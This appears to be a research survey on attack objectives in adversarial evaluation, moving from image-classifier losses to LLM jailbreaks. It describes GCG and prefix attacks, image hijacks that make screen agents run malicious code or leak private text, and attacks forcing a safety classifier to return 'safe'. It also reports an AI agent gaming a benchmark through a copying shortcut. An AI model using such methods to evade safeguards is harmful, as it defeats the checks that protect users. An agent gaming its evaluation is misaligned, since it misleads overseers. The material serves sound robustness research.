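$$\log(e^{a}+e^{-a}) + \sqrt{0.64-a^2}, \qquad \text{with slope} \quad \tanh a - \frac{a}{\sqrt{0.64-a^2}}.$$

For positive $a$, $\tanh a$ is less than $a$ and the fraction is at least $1.25a$, so the slope is negative. By symmetry, the maximum is at $a=0$. Maximising cross-entropy therefore gives the shift $(0,\,0.8)$.

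An attacker using margin loss looks for the shift that puts one rival furthest ahead. For class 3 the margin is $a-(1-b)=a+b-1$, which is largest when $a$ and $b$ are equal, at $0.8/\sqrt2\approx0.566$. (Class 2 gives the mirror image, with $a=-0.566$.)

| Shift | Logits | Cross-entropy | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 0 | 0.55 | −1 | Class 1 |
| (0, 0.8) | 0.2, 0, 0 | **0.97** | −0.2 | Class 1 |
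| (0.566, 0.566) | 0.434, −0.566, 0.566 | 0.92 | **+0.131** | Class 3 |

Maximising cross-entropy fails here because the loss depends on the scores of both incorrect classes. Moving along the first coordinate raises one of these scores and lowers the other by the same amount, and at the starting point the two effects on the loss cancel. The gradient therefore points along the second coordinate, in a direction that lowers the correct class's score without raising either of the others. The attack ends with the two incorrect classes tied slightly below the correct class, although an error requires only one of them to score above it.

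The loss has a single peak within the budget, and gradient steps lead to it from any starting point, so the search is not the cause of the failure. Random guessing would do better. About 5% of the allowed shifts change the answer, so a hundred random guesses have a 99% chance of hitting one. The same failure occurs at every budget between about 0.71, where the first errors appear, and 1, beyond which maximising cross-entropy finds them too.

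Cross-entropy became the default attack loss because it is the default training loss. It suits training better because, suitably scaled, it is an upper bound on the right-or-wrong error, so lowering it forces the error down too. Raising that bound in an attack doesn't necessarily raise the error, which is why Robey and colleagues argue that attackers and developers should use different losses.

### Why inconsistent losses often work anyway

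An attack that maximises an inconsistent loss may miss the true worst case, but it doesn't always. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues attacked runs three networks, two of them with low-precision arithmetic, and returns the majority vote. They averaged the three networks' probabilities and maximised the cross-entropy of the average, although they knew this loss was inconsistent. The following invented cases show why the loss is inconsistent.

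| Probability of the correct class in each network | Loss of the average | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.51, 0.00 | 1.08 | Correct |
| 0.49, 0.49, 1.00 (one rival gets the rest) | 0.42 | Wrong |

The attacker needs to fool only two networks, but the loss also rewards progress toward fooling the third. Tramèr and colleagues tried this loss before spending time on anything better, and accuracy fell to 1.5%. The defence's own evaluation had reported 13.5% accuracy under changes three times as large.

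They call the result surprising and don't explain it, but the uncertain range suggests a reason. There are ten classes, so if two of the three networks still chose the correct one, each would give it a probability of at least 10%, and the average could not fall below 6.7%. A loss above 2.71 means the average is below 6.7%, so the correct class cannot have a majority. On a weak defence, the attacker can push the loss well past 2.71, and the uncertain range no longer matters. An inconsistent loss is most dangerous on a network with some robustness, where even the best attack ends inside that range.

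Another of the thirteen defences fits this account. It trains one detector per class against attacks, and each detector scores how well a picture fits its class. In one version, the system chooses the class with the highest score, or rejects the picture if that score is too low. The defence's developers attacked it by maximising the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 5 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. A change that lifts these scores to 9, 6 and 5 raises the objective from 1 to 6, but the system still answers "cat". Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn, raising its score relative to the others, and robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

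In the other version, an ordinary classifier picks the class, and only that class's detector has to accept the image. The original attack fooled the classifier and then raised the score of whichever wrong class's detector scored highest, even if the classifier had chosen a different class. Correcting this lowered robust accuracy from 30% to 11%. Both new attacks changed the loss and also tried each wrong class separately, so the drops in accuracy don't measure the effect of the inconsistency alone.

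### A loss can be consistent for one system and not another

Margin loss is consistent for a plain classifier, but not when the system can also reject suspicious inputs. Another defence in the same collection adds random noise to a picture and checks how the logits move. Pictures fail this check if they are close to the boundary between two classes or if the network is abnormally confident about them. PGD keeps raising its loss after the network's answer has changed, which produces this abnormal confidence, so beyond a certain point a higher loss makes the attack easier to detect.

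The defence's developers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues chose an ordinary picture from another class and searched for a change that made the network's logits match that picture's. The defence then caught 17% of the attacks in its simpler setting and 10% in its stronger one. When they also averaged over the noise during the search, the defence caught none, and every picture still fooled the classifier.

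Uesato and colleagues had found the same thing with a detector that flags pictures that a separate model assigns a low probability. It caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of normal pictures. When they kept PGD as the search but added a term to the objective that rewards a high probability under the separate model, the detector caught none of the attacks. Whether an objective is consistent therefore depends on the success criterion, and an evaluator has to recheck consistency whenever a developer adds a component that can change or withhold the answer.

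### The statistical meaning of consistency

Statisticians call a training loss "consistent" if, for every possible distribution of data, any sequence of classifiers that drives the average loss to its minimum also drives the error rate to its minimum. This definition concerns whether training on the loss leads to the best classifier, whereas Tramèr and colleagues ask whether attacking with it leads to the worst input.

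Many common losses pass the statistical test in ordinary training. Far fewer pass when an attacker may alter each input first, as Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) show in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*. Let $\phi(\alpha)$ be the loss when the classifier gives the correct one of two classes a score of $\alpha$, with positive scores meaning a right answer. Under mild assumptions, $\phi$ is consistent against an attacker if and only if

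$$\inf_{\alpha}\ \tfrac12\big[\phi(\alpha)+\phi(-\alpha)\big] < \phi(0).$$

The left side is the lowest average loss possible on an input that belongs to either class with equal probability. The condition requires that some nonzero score give a lower average loss on such an input than a score of zero does. Cross-entropy fails this condition because its loss is 0.69 at zero, while a score of 1 in either direction gives a loss of 0.31 or 1.31, depending on the class, which averages 0.81. Every convex loss (one whose graph never bends downwards) fails for the same reason. The $\rho$-margin loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as the score rises from 0 to $\rho$ and is flat elsewhere, meets the condition. A score of $\rho$ in either direction gives a loss of 0 or 1, which averages 0.5, compared with 1 at zero.

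The proof of failure uses two classes mixed evenly throughout a ball and an attacker who can move any point to any other. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, which is the best possible. A second classifier gives a slightly negative score everywhere except at the centre, where its score is slightly positive. The attacker can always reach a wrong answer, so this classifier's error rate is 100%. But as its scores shrink towards zero, its loss approaches the minimum, so minimising the loss does not favour the constant classifier.

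With two classes, cross-entropy is therefore consistent for the attacker but not for the developer. Because there is only one rival class, the same input maximises both the margin and cross-entropy. Giving the attacker a separate loss, as Robey and colleagues propose, therefore changes nothing, and the result of Frank and Niles-Weed still applies.

### Models that adapt to the attack

An attack that works well on current models can give poor estimates of worst-case behaviour once developers train against it. The risk that Uesato and colleagues measure with a given attacker depends on the whole attack, not just its loss. Developers who train models to reduce this measured risk, or who keep whichever defence scores best on it, may get models that defeat the attacker but have as many errors as before.

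Robey and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network on images generated by the single-step fast gradient sign method and another on images generated by ten-step PGD. They tested both networks with the single-step attack and several stronger ones, at the best point in training and at the end.

| Network | Accuracy under the single-step attack | Lowest accuracy under the stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|
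| Single-step training, best point | 94.3% | 40.3% |
| Single-step training, end | 94.2% | 0.0% |
| PGD training, best point | 52.0% | 43.6% |
| PGD training, end | 47.4% | 39.5% |

On the PGD-trained network, the single-step attack overestimates robustness by about eight points, a typical error for a weak search. On the network trained against the single-step attack, the overestimate is 54 points at the best stage of training and 94 at the end. Robustness to the stronger attacks vanished during training, while the single-step figure hardly changed. That figure should have raised suspicion by itself, because it was higher than the final network's 75.4% accuracy on unmodified pictures. Worst-case accuracy cannot exceed accuracy on unmodified pictures, since the attacker may leave a picture unchanged.

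The weakness here was in the search, since PGD commonly follows the same loss. Models can exploit a bad objective in the same way, but the remedy is different. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking first whether a perfect search would find the true worst case, and then whether the objective is smooth enough to search. Many evaluations at the time failed the first test because attackers optimised pictures against an undefended classifier and hoped they would also fool the defended one. The picture-cleaning defence that fell from 75% to 0% was originally tested this way. Uesato and colleagues broke it by running ordinary PGD on the complete system.

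A related defence, PixelDefend, fails the second test. It cleans each picture through a long series of small adjustments, and the gradient fades as it passes back through them. Uesato and colleagues replaced the gradients with estimates from random changes to the picture, which reduced accuracy to 10%, compared with 75% under the strongest original attack.

A problem with the search can look like a problem with the objective. In one evaluation that Tramèr and colleagues examined, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and 32% with margin loss. They found that the code omitted the usual step of keeping only the sign of each gradient entry. Cross-entropy gradients can be 100,000 times smaller on confident answers than on uncertain ones, so without that step the attack barely changed the input. The probability margin in Carlini and Wagner's comparison was consistent, but it still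 failed on 82% of the hardest target classes because the search could not maximise it.

Adversarial training with a strong attack seems to leave a smaller gap. Uesato and colleagues tested one such network, which kept 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under their gradient-free search. The search succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of the pictures. They describe this evidence as far from conclusive. Both attacks used a margin loss, so their agreement is better evidence about the search than about the objective.

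### How close do attacks come to exact answers?

On small networks, researchers can compute the true worst case and compare it with what an attack finds. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, did this for networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Once it is known which units are on and which are off, the whole network is a linear function. Let a unit have input $v$, known to lie between $l$ and $u$, and output $w$. With a switch $a$ that must be 0 or 1, the constraints

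$$w \ge v,\quad w \ge 0,\quad w \le v - l(1-a),\quad w \le u\,a$$

force $w=v$ when $a=1$ and $w=0$ when $a=0$. A solver then looks for a setting of the switches and an allowed picture that make a wrong class win. Given enough time, it either finds one or proves that none exists.

The number of settings doubles with every switch, but most units don't need one, because the bounds show that they stay on, or stay off, for every allowed change to a picture. In one network with 4,804 units, an average of only 121 per picture needed a switch, and the solver took 3.5 seconds per picture.

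Tjeng and colleagues obtained exact results for four MNIST networks of the same design, each trained to withstand a different size of change. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The last column leaves out pictures the network got wrong even without an attack.

| Allowed change per pixel | Error without attack | Error found by PGD | Exact error | Share of vulnerable pictures that PGD found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
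| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 82% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 79% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 57% |

At the smallest budget, PGD's estimate is off by about a quarter of a percentage point. At the largest, it is off by nearly ten points, and the attack missed more than two in five of the pictures that had a harmful change within the budget. The misses were concentrated among pictures whose smallest harmful change was close to the limit. Tjeng and colleagues attribute this to the search, because few starting points lead to the errors when they occupy only a small part of the allowed region. They also warn that a developer could train a network to have many errors just inside the limit, which would make it look robust to PGD. An inconsistent loss can produce the same pattern of misses near the limit, as in the three-class example, where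 the smallest harmful shift is 0.71 and the budget is 0.8.

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, better isolate the effect of the search, because their attack used a logit margin, which is consistent. They measured the smallest change that makes a small MNIST network choose a particular wrong class. Starting from the attack's result, they used a verifier to check repeatedly whether a smaller change would work, until they found the true minimum. Across ten pictures and nine wrong classes each, counting only the runs that finished, the attack's changes were on average about 12% larger than necessary when measured by the largest change to any pixel.

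In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result, because the search had settled in a local minimum, a point that no small step improves. Taking random steps before the search did little to help. One small step towards the true minimum was enough for the search to find it, but an attacker doesn't know which direction that is.

An overshoot of 12% matters most near a fixed limit. If the smallest harmful change to a picture is 0.095 and the attack finds one of 0.106, an evaluation with a limit of 0.1 wrongly counts the picture as safe. The overshoot has less effect on comparisons between networks. On the 35 cases that the verifier solved for both an ordinary and an adversarially trained network, adversarial training made the smallest harmful change 4.2 times larger. The attack alone would have given a factor of 4.3.

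### The limits of exact verification

Carlini and colleagues checked a network with fewer than 100 hidden units, yet only 38 of the 90 runs on its ordinary version finished under the per-pixel limit. Tjeng and colleagues checked a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units and ran out of time on only 0.31% of the pictures. PGD had found an error rate of 76.52%, and the true rate was between 77.29% and 77.60%. However, this network misclassified 72.93% of the pictures without any attack, so it had little robustness to measure.

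How hard a network is to verify can depend more on its training than on its size. The large network was trained with a method that also makes verification easier. Another network had only 500 units, but about 300 of them stayed undecided on a typical picture, and the solver timed out on 16% of the test set. PGD found an error of 11.51% on that network, and the solver could establish only that the true error was between 14.36% and 30.81%. Exact comparisons therefore come mostly from networks that are small or easy to verify, and attacks may do better or worse on others.

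For larger networks, evaluators have to rely on agreement between attacks. The attack that closely matched AutoAttack in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* maximises the margin for each wrong class separately, an approach Robey and colleagues derived from the margin result. With 30 steps of a standard optimiser, it came within 0.03 to 0.17 points of AutoAttack on nine leading CIFAR-10 networks and ran about five times faster. AutoAttack's figure was lower on all nine, so a consistent loss did not make up for every weakness in the search. Two attacks that agree may also miss the same pictures, especially those whose smallest harmful change lies just inside the limit.

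## What does an exact-string target measure?

With language models, evaluators can avoid having to judge whether a free-text answer is harmful by choosing a complete text in advance and counting only that text as a failure. The attacker then looks for an input $x$ that makes the model likely to write the chosen text $y^*$ word for word. The objective is

$$\log P(y^*\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(y^*_i\mid x,\,y^*_1,\dots,y^*_{i-1}),$$

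where $y^*_i$ is the $i$th of the text's $n$ tokens. The sum is minus the text's cross-entropy loss.

An exact-string target makes success unambiguous. A program can compare the output with the target, so there are no false positives from a judge. Scoring a fixed text also takes little compute.

The prompt that makes the target most probable can still fail the check if the evaluator looks only at the greedy answer. Suppose one prompt gives 19 tokens of a 20-token target a probability of 0.99 each, but gives the remaining token 0.40 and a rival token 0.60. The whole string has a probability of 33%, but the greedy answer takes the rival and misses the target. A second prompt gives every target token 0.90, so the string's probability is only 12%, but the greedy answer matches it. An attacker who maximises the string's probability keeps the first prompt, which fails the check. Any prompt that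 gives the string a probability above 50% passes, because each target token must then be more likely than all its rivals together.

### One text among many

If the target text is harmful, its probability is a lower bound on the probability of harm:

$$P(\text{harm}\mid x)=\sum_{y\ \text{harmful}}P(y\mid x)\ \ge\ P(y^*\mid x).$$

The bound is usually very loose, because a model can give the same harmful answer in many wordings. Suppose one prompt makes a model comply every time with a 20-token answer. At each position the model chooses evenly between two tokens, and the answer is harmful whichever it chooses. The probability of harm is 100%, but there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible answers, so each has a probability of only about one in a million. A second prompt produces the target string 12% of the time and a harmless answer otherwise. It is far less dangerous, but the exact-string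 objective ranks it first because it is more than 100,000 times as likely to produce the target.

Research on memorisation shows that a model can be much more likely to produce a near-copy of a text than an exact copy. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave models 50 tokens from a text in their training data and measured the probability that they would continue with the next 50. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact continuation and at least a 71.6% chance of producing a version within five token edits (insertions, deletions or substitutions).

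In the median extractable passage, the exact text accounted for at most 27.5% of this near-verbatim probability for Llama 2 7B on the same book, and at most 0.03% for OLMo 2 7B on Wikipedia articles. Some passages had no chance of appearing exactly but more than an 85% chance of appearing nearly verbatim. This can happen because Cooper and colleagues sampled only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so a passage cannot appear exactly if any of its tokens falls outside those 40. Typical differences from the exact text were as small as a space after a dash.

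An exact-string target should suit memorised text best, since training has pushed the model towards one particular wording. A harmful answer that the model composes itself has no such wording, so any one string probably accounts for much less of the total probability. Some researchers have therefore changed the target. The attack in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026), for example, aims at a meaning instead of particular tokens.

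### Tests with known answers

A short target loses less probability to other wordings, but the search can still fail to find an input that produces it. In their 2023 toxicity study, Carlini and colleagues targeted strings of one to three tokens. They placed the attacker's tokens either before the user's question or after it, closer to the model's answer.

| Model | ARCA, after the question | GBDA, after | ARCA, before | GBDA, before |
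|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (no chat or safety training) | 84% | 16% | 67% | 12% |
| LLaMA (chat training only) | 61% | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| Vicuna (chat and safety training) | 8% | 1% | 6% | 0% |

LLaMA's results are a reason to doubt that safety training is as good a defence as these figures alone suggest. ARCA's success on LLaMA fell from 61% to 2% when the attacker's tokens were moved further from the answer. LLaMA had no safety training, so the low figure must come from the attack's difficulty in controlling the output from a distance.

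The tests on GPT-2, of which ARCA passed 11% and GBDA 3%, measured this weakness directly. To build them, the researchers looked for text that nearly always leads to the same next token, as "Barack" leads to "Obama". They put many short sequences, up to a million of them chosen at random, in front of such a text and recorded what the model wrote next. An opening bracket before "Barack", for example, might make the model close the bracket instead. The rarest output became the target, and the attack had to find an input that produced it.

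Letting the attacker control more tokens than the known solution needed made the tests easier. With ten times as many tokens, ARCA passed 30.6% of the tests and GBDA 9.5%. The targets were harmless and deliberately rare, with a frequency of about one in a million, so these pass rates don't show how often the attacks can produce toxic words. ARCA produced toxic words on GPT-2 in 84% of cases, but an evaluator who had seen only that result would have had too much confidence in the attack.

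### The same target through an image

Carlini and colleagues then attacked models that accept images as well as text. They again maximised the probability of a chosen toxic opening, but changed the pixels of an image instead of the words of a prompt. The attack succeeded every time on all four systems they tested, several of them built on Vicuna. The search can follow the gradient because pixels can change by tiny amounts, whereas changing a prompt means replacing whole tokens.

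Toxic output followed when a search could maximise the objective, so the objective was not what had stopped the text attacks. However, the success of images doesn't prove that a suitable text prompt exists, because a picture can put a model into internal states that no sequence of words would produce. The researchers conjectured that such a prompt exists, and a month later a better text search largely confirmed this for Vicuna.

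In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) compared image and text attacks on one model, LLaVA, using the same exact-match rule. Each attack had to make the model output a fixed sentence whatever the user asked. The best images succeeded every time, but the best text attack succeeded only 13.5% of the time. The rule explains part of this gap, because most of the text attack's outputs contained the target sentence followed by extra tokens. Those outputs would have counted as successes in the toxicity study, which accepted the target word anywhere in the output.

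*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) removed the restriction to real tokens without using images. Its objective was to match a pattern of internal activity that makes a model answer in German. When 20 freely adjustable vectors replaced the 20 tokens, the attack succeeded on 97% of prompts for one small model and 93% for another. The paper concludes that the search over tokens had been a limitation. The same reservation applies as with images, since the vectors need not correspond to any words.

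### Strings against behaviours

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the text search that succeeded on Vicuna. GCG uses gradients to shortlist promising token swaps anywhere in the attacker's text, tries a sample of them and keeps the best. AutoPrompt, an older method, is almost identical but considers swaps at only one position in each step.

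Zou and colleagues tested these methods on two tasks. In the "harmful strings" task, an attack succeeds only if the model outputs an exact text, between 3 and 44 tokens long. In the "harmful behaviours" task, an attack succeeds if the model makes any reasonable attempt to carry out a harmful request, and deciding whether it has can require human judgement. The table gives the results for 100 cases of each task, with a separate attack for each case.

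| Search | Model | Exact strings | Behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Vicuna 7B | 88% | 99% |
| GCG | Llama 2 7B | 57% | 56% |
| AutoPrompt | Vicuna 7B | 25% | 95% |
| AutoPrompt | Llama 2 7B | 3% | 45% |

An evaluator using AutoPrompt would conclude that Vicuna resists three quarters of attacks when the target is an exact string, but almost none when the target is a behaviour. With GCG, the gap between the two success rates shrinks to 11 points on Vicuna and disappears on Llama 2, so AutoPrompt's low string scores were mostly a result of its weak search. Exact strings also separate the two methods much better. On Vicuna, AutoPrompt and GCG are 63 points apart on strings but only 4 points apart on behaviours, at 95% and 99%.

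The comparison holds the model and the search method fixed, but it doesn't isolate the objective. For behaviours, the attack maximised the probability of an affirmative prefix instead of a full answer, and the criterion for success was different. The attacker also controlled the entire prompt in the strings task, but only the text after a fixed harmful request in the behaviours task. Full control of the prompt makes the strings task easier, and may be why GCG did as well against Llama 2 on strings as on behaviours.

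When the attacker has less control, the gap can be very large. In the LLaVA experiment, the text attack that produced the exact sentence 13.5% of the time succeeded on 82% of harmful requests when scored by hand. In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) adapted AutoDAN, an effective jailbreak method, to the strings task. The better of its two versions produced only one of the 574 strings on Vicuna 7B, while their own method produced 79%. They ran AutoDAN with its default settings, so tuning might have helped.

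Prompts optimised on one model and replayed on another never produced the target string. Yet Zou and colleagues had used the same kind of transfer to make GPT-3.5 comply with up to 87% of harmful requests. An evaluator who relied on the exact-string result would have missed almost all of this risk.

### Copying the target

An attack can also produce a string by putting it in the prompt and getting the model to repeat it, which draws out no harmful knowledge or intention. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) gives the harmless example of "over the lazy dog". A model may write those words because the prompt tells it to repeat them, or because the prompt contains the start of the familiar sentence about the quick brown fox. Both prompts score highly on the objective, but only the second depends on something the model has learned.

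Hayase and colleagues found that their attacks on a version of GPT-3.5 depended heavily on putting the target string in the initial prompt. They began each attack with a prompt that repeated the target, and the model produced 28% of the strings before any search. When they started from random tokens instead, only two of the first 20 attacks succeeded.

Target length mattered for a related reason. With 20-token prompts, the attack produced 97.9% of strings no longer than the prompt, but few of the longer ones. The researchers retried the 39 longer strings that had failed, this time with 40-token prompts, and the attack produced all of them. An evaluator who had stopped after the first attempt might have thought that the model resisted those 39 strings because of their content.

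A high success rate is hard to interpret because the model may only be copying text from the prompt. If a model repeats an insult that the user has just typed, the attacker has gained control over its output, but nobody has learned anything new. Researchers who want to rule out copying can limit the length of the prompt. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) measures memorisation by finding the shortest prompt that produces a text exactly and comparing the two lengths. A prompt that contains the text can't be much shorter than the text itself, so copying doesn't count as memorisation.

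### When the exact string is the real goal

Some failures depend on the exact text. A leaked password with one wrong character is useless, and a command with a missing bracket won't run. In these cases, an exact-string objective measures the failure itself rather than standing in for a vaguer notion of harm.

Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, studied agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots. They altered part of a desktop background or a social media picture so that the agent would write a particular malicious program, which the computer immediately ran. The two target programs were 33 and 52 tokens long, and only an exact match counted. On tasks and desktop screens they had not used to develop the attacks, both attacks succeeded every time with greedy decoding and about 90% of the time with sampling. When they replaced the component that labels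 items on the screen, the success rates with sampling fell to 36% and 24%.

Aichberger and colleagues chose a complete program as the target because looser attacks often failed later, when the agent complied but couldn't write working code. An exact-string target doesn't depend on the model's skill in this way. It still gives only a lower bound on the harm, since many other programs would do the same damage.

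Tool calls are similar. In *ToolTweak* (2025), the attacker writes a tool's name and description to maximise the probability that an agent will call it, summed over many user requests. Bailey and colleagues tried to make LLaVA send a user's private text to an attacker through an email command. The command had to be valid and go to the right address, but the message only had to contain the private text. That rule fits the goal better than a full match would, because extra words in the email don't undo the leak. Image attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time, and the text attack never did.

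The most established use of exact-string targets is measuring memorisation. According to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), the standard test, both in research and in release reports for frontier models, is whether a model reproduces the rest of a training passage exactly. Studies such as *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) now also use the passage's log-probability, which can reveal a risk that greedy decoding misses. But a court or a person whose data has leaked is unlikely to care about a changed comma, so the exact string can be too narrow a target even for memorisation.

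### Exact strings as a test of the search

Exact strings are also useful for measuring the search algorithm rather than the model. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that write and improve attack algorithms on their own. In one experiment, each target was a sequence of ten random tokens. Such a target has no meaning for an attack to exploit, so success should depend on how well the algorithm optimises.

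The best algorithm from the coding agent Claude Code was then tested on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in the documents it reads. The attack had to make the model output one fixed word, and it succeeded in all 50 cases. The best older method, after extensive automatic tuning, succeeded in 82%. The algorithm had been developed without using this model or this task.

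The copying shortcut was possible even with random strings. The prompt was longer than the target, and within eight attempts an agent running GPT-5.5 exploited this by starting its search from a prompt that contained the target. The resulting method had the lowest loss on new random strings of any method from the four AI models compared, 0.04 against 0.24 for the next best, but it did worse than the tuned older method on Meta-SecAlign. The researchers excluded it from the main comparison and told the agent to stop using the shortcut.

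A second experiment attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The target was a fixed output that skips the model's reasoning and returns the verdict "safe". On 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the best new algorithm succeeded 80% of the time and the best existing one 48%. An attacker needs only the verdict, so this target is stricter than necessary. It could steer the search away from inputs that lead the model to the wrong verdict after long reasoning.

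In both experiments, the final task was again to force a fixed output. The results are good evidence that an algorithm that forces random strings well will also force other strings well, even on a hardened model. They are much weaker evidence that it would find the prompt that produces the most harmful free-form answers, because a better search still maximises the probability of a single text.

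## What does a target opening such as 'Sure, here is' measure?

An attacker who wants any harmful answer, rather than one particular text, can optimise for only the first few words and let the model generate the rest. The usual target is an affirmative prefix, a compliant opening such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. Zou and colleagues used such openings with GCG in the behaviours task, and many later attacks kept them. Scoring an opening takes little compute, and the attacker doesn't have to guess the wording of the rest of the answer.

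However, an opening does no harm by itself. Write $o$ for the opening. The probability of a harmful answer to input $x$ is

$$P(\text{harm}\mid x)=P(o\mid x)\,P(\text{harm}\mid x,o)+\big(1-P(o\mid x)\big)\,P(\text{harm}\mid x,\text{not }o),$$

and the objective contains only $P(o\mid x)$. If the model nearly always complies after the opening and almost never complies without it, then $P(o\mid x)$ is close to the probability of harm. Otherwise it can be far too high or far too low. Unlike the probability of a complete harmful string, it isn't even a lower bound.

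### Why models continued as they had begun

The link between a model's opening words and the rest of its answer comes largely from the way developers train models to refuse. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that this training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens, a result they call shallow safety alignment. They found that Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases.

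The researchers then tried prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's answer and letting the model continue. They prefilled a refusal phrase for the base version of Llama 2, which has had no safety training, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A model can therefore look fairly safe after learning little more than how to begin a refusal.

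Qi and colleagues also compared the base and safety-trained models at each token of a set of harmful answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the two models' probabilities for token $v$. It is zero when the models agree completely, and it was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Ordinary training puts little pressure on the later ones. People who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then refuse, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal seldom produces a harmful beginning for reinforcement learning to penalise. In the extreme case, a model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0 and all the later tokens a probability of 1. The whole answer has a probability of 0, but anyone who can obtain the first token gets the rest.

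To see what deeper training would do, the researchers trained Llama 2 further on 256 examples, many of which start with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal.

| Attack on Llama 2 7B Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on the 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
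| GCG, on its original test set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Unusual sampling settings, on the 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The attacks in the first two rows closely resemble the training, so their large drops are unsurprising. GCG's lower figures are harder to interpret. GCG optimises for a target opening, and the new training weakens the link between that opening and what follows, so some of the drop may mean only that GCG has become a worse measure of worst-case behaviour. The attack in the last row has no target opening, so its result suggests that the model did become safer.

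Later studies also connect depth with resistance to supplied openings. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) reports that the most resistant models had moved furthest from the base model's probabilities. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of training raised the average suppression of unsafe text at tokens 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0, and the resulting models resisted supplied openings better. Standard methods can still leave the protection shallow. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026), supplying an agreeing opening to models with standard safety fine-tuning raised attack success by 59 percentage points, to 65%, on Gemma 2 2B and by 40 points, to 43%, on Llama 3.1 8B.

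### An objective with two faults

Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, examined the opening itself as an objective. They start from an ideal objective, the total probability of all harmful answers, and set the usual one beside it. Written as quantities to maximise, the two are

$$\log\sum_{y\ \text{harmful}}P(y\mid x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log P(o\mid x)=\log\sum_{c}P(oc\mid x),$$

where $c$ runs over every possible continuation of the opening. If each answer is either harmful or harmless, the first sum is exactly the quantity that $W$ maximises. Nobody can compute it, because it has far too many terms. The second sum is easy, since its terms add up to the probability of the opening, but it covers a different set of answers.

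Some answers that begin with the target opening are harmless, so the objective is misspecified. The attack can reach a near-perfect score even if the model stops after the opening or changes the subject. The objective is also overconstrained, because it gives no credit for harmful answers that begin differently. This also makes the search harder, since the attacker has to force a phrase that the model may rarely use. In the earlier example of four prompts, A illustrates the misspecification and D the overconstraint.

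To measure these faults, Zhu and colleagues ran GCG with the usual opening on four models and 50 highly harmful requests, then labelled 800 answers by hand. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer was complete, on topic, detailed and realistic. Roughly 90% of attacks failed on each model. In the main experiment, which they scored with an automated judge they built, the models failed in different ways.

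| Model | Success | Refusal | Incomplete answer | Off-topic or unrealistic answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13.0% | 72.3% | 0.0% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.8% | 45.6% | 22.1% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8% | 48.3% | 16.8% | 18.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.2% | 4.0% | 17.0% | 67.8% |

The attack had almost the same success rate on Llama 2 and Gemma 2, but Llama 2 usually refused, while Gemma 2 usually began its answer as the attacker wanted and then wrote something harmless. In one of the unrealistic answers that Zhu and colleagues print, a model treats a request about planting a bomb as a question about gardening.

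A better search would not have solved this. In the labelled data, attacks that reached a lower loss led to fewer refusals but more incomplete and off-topic answers, so the failure rate stayed above 80%. Zhu and colleagues then supplied the opening themselves, which is equivalent to a loss of zero. The refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not significantly higher than in the ordinary attack.

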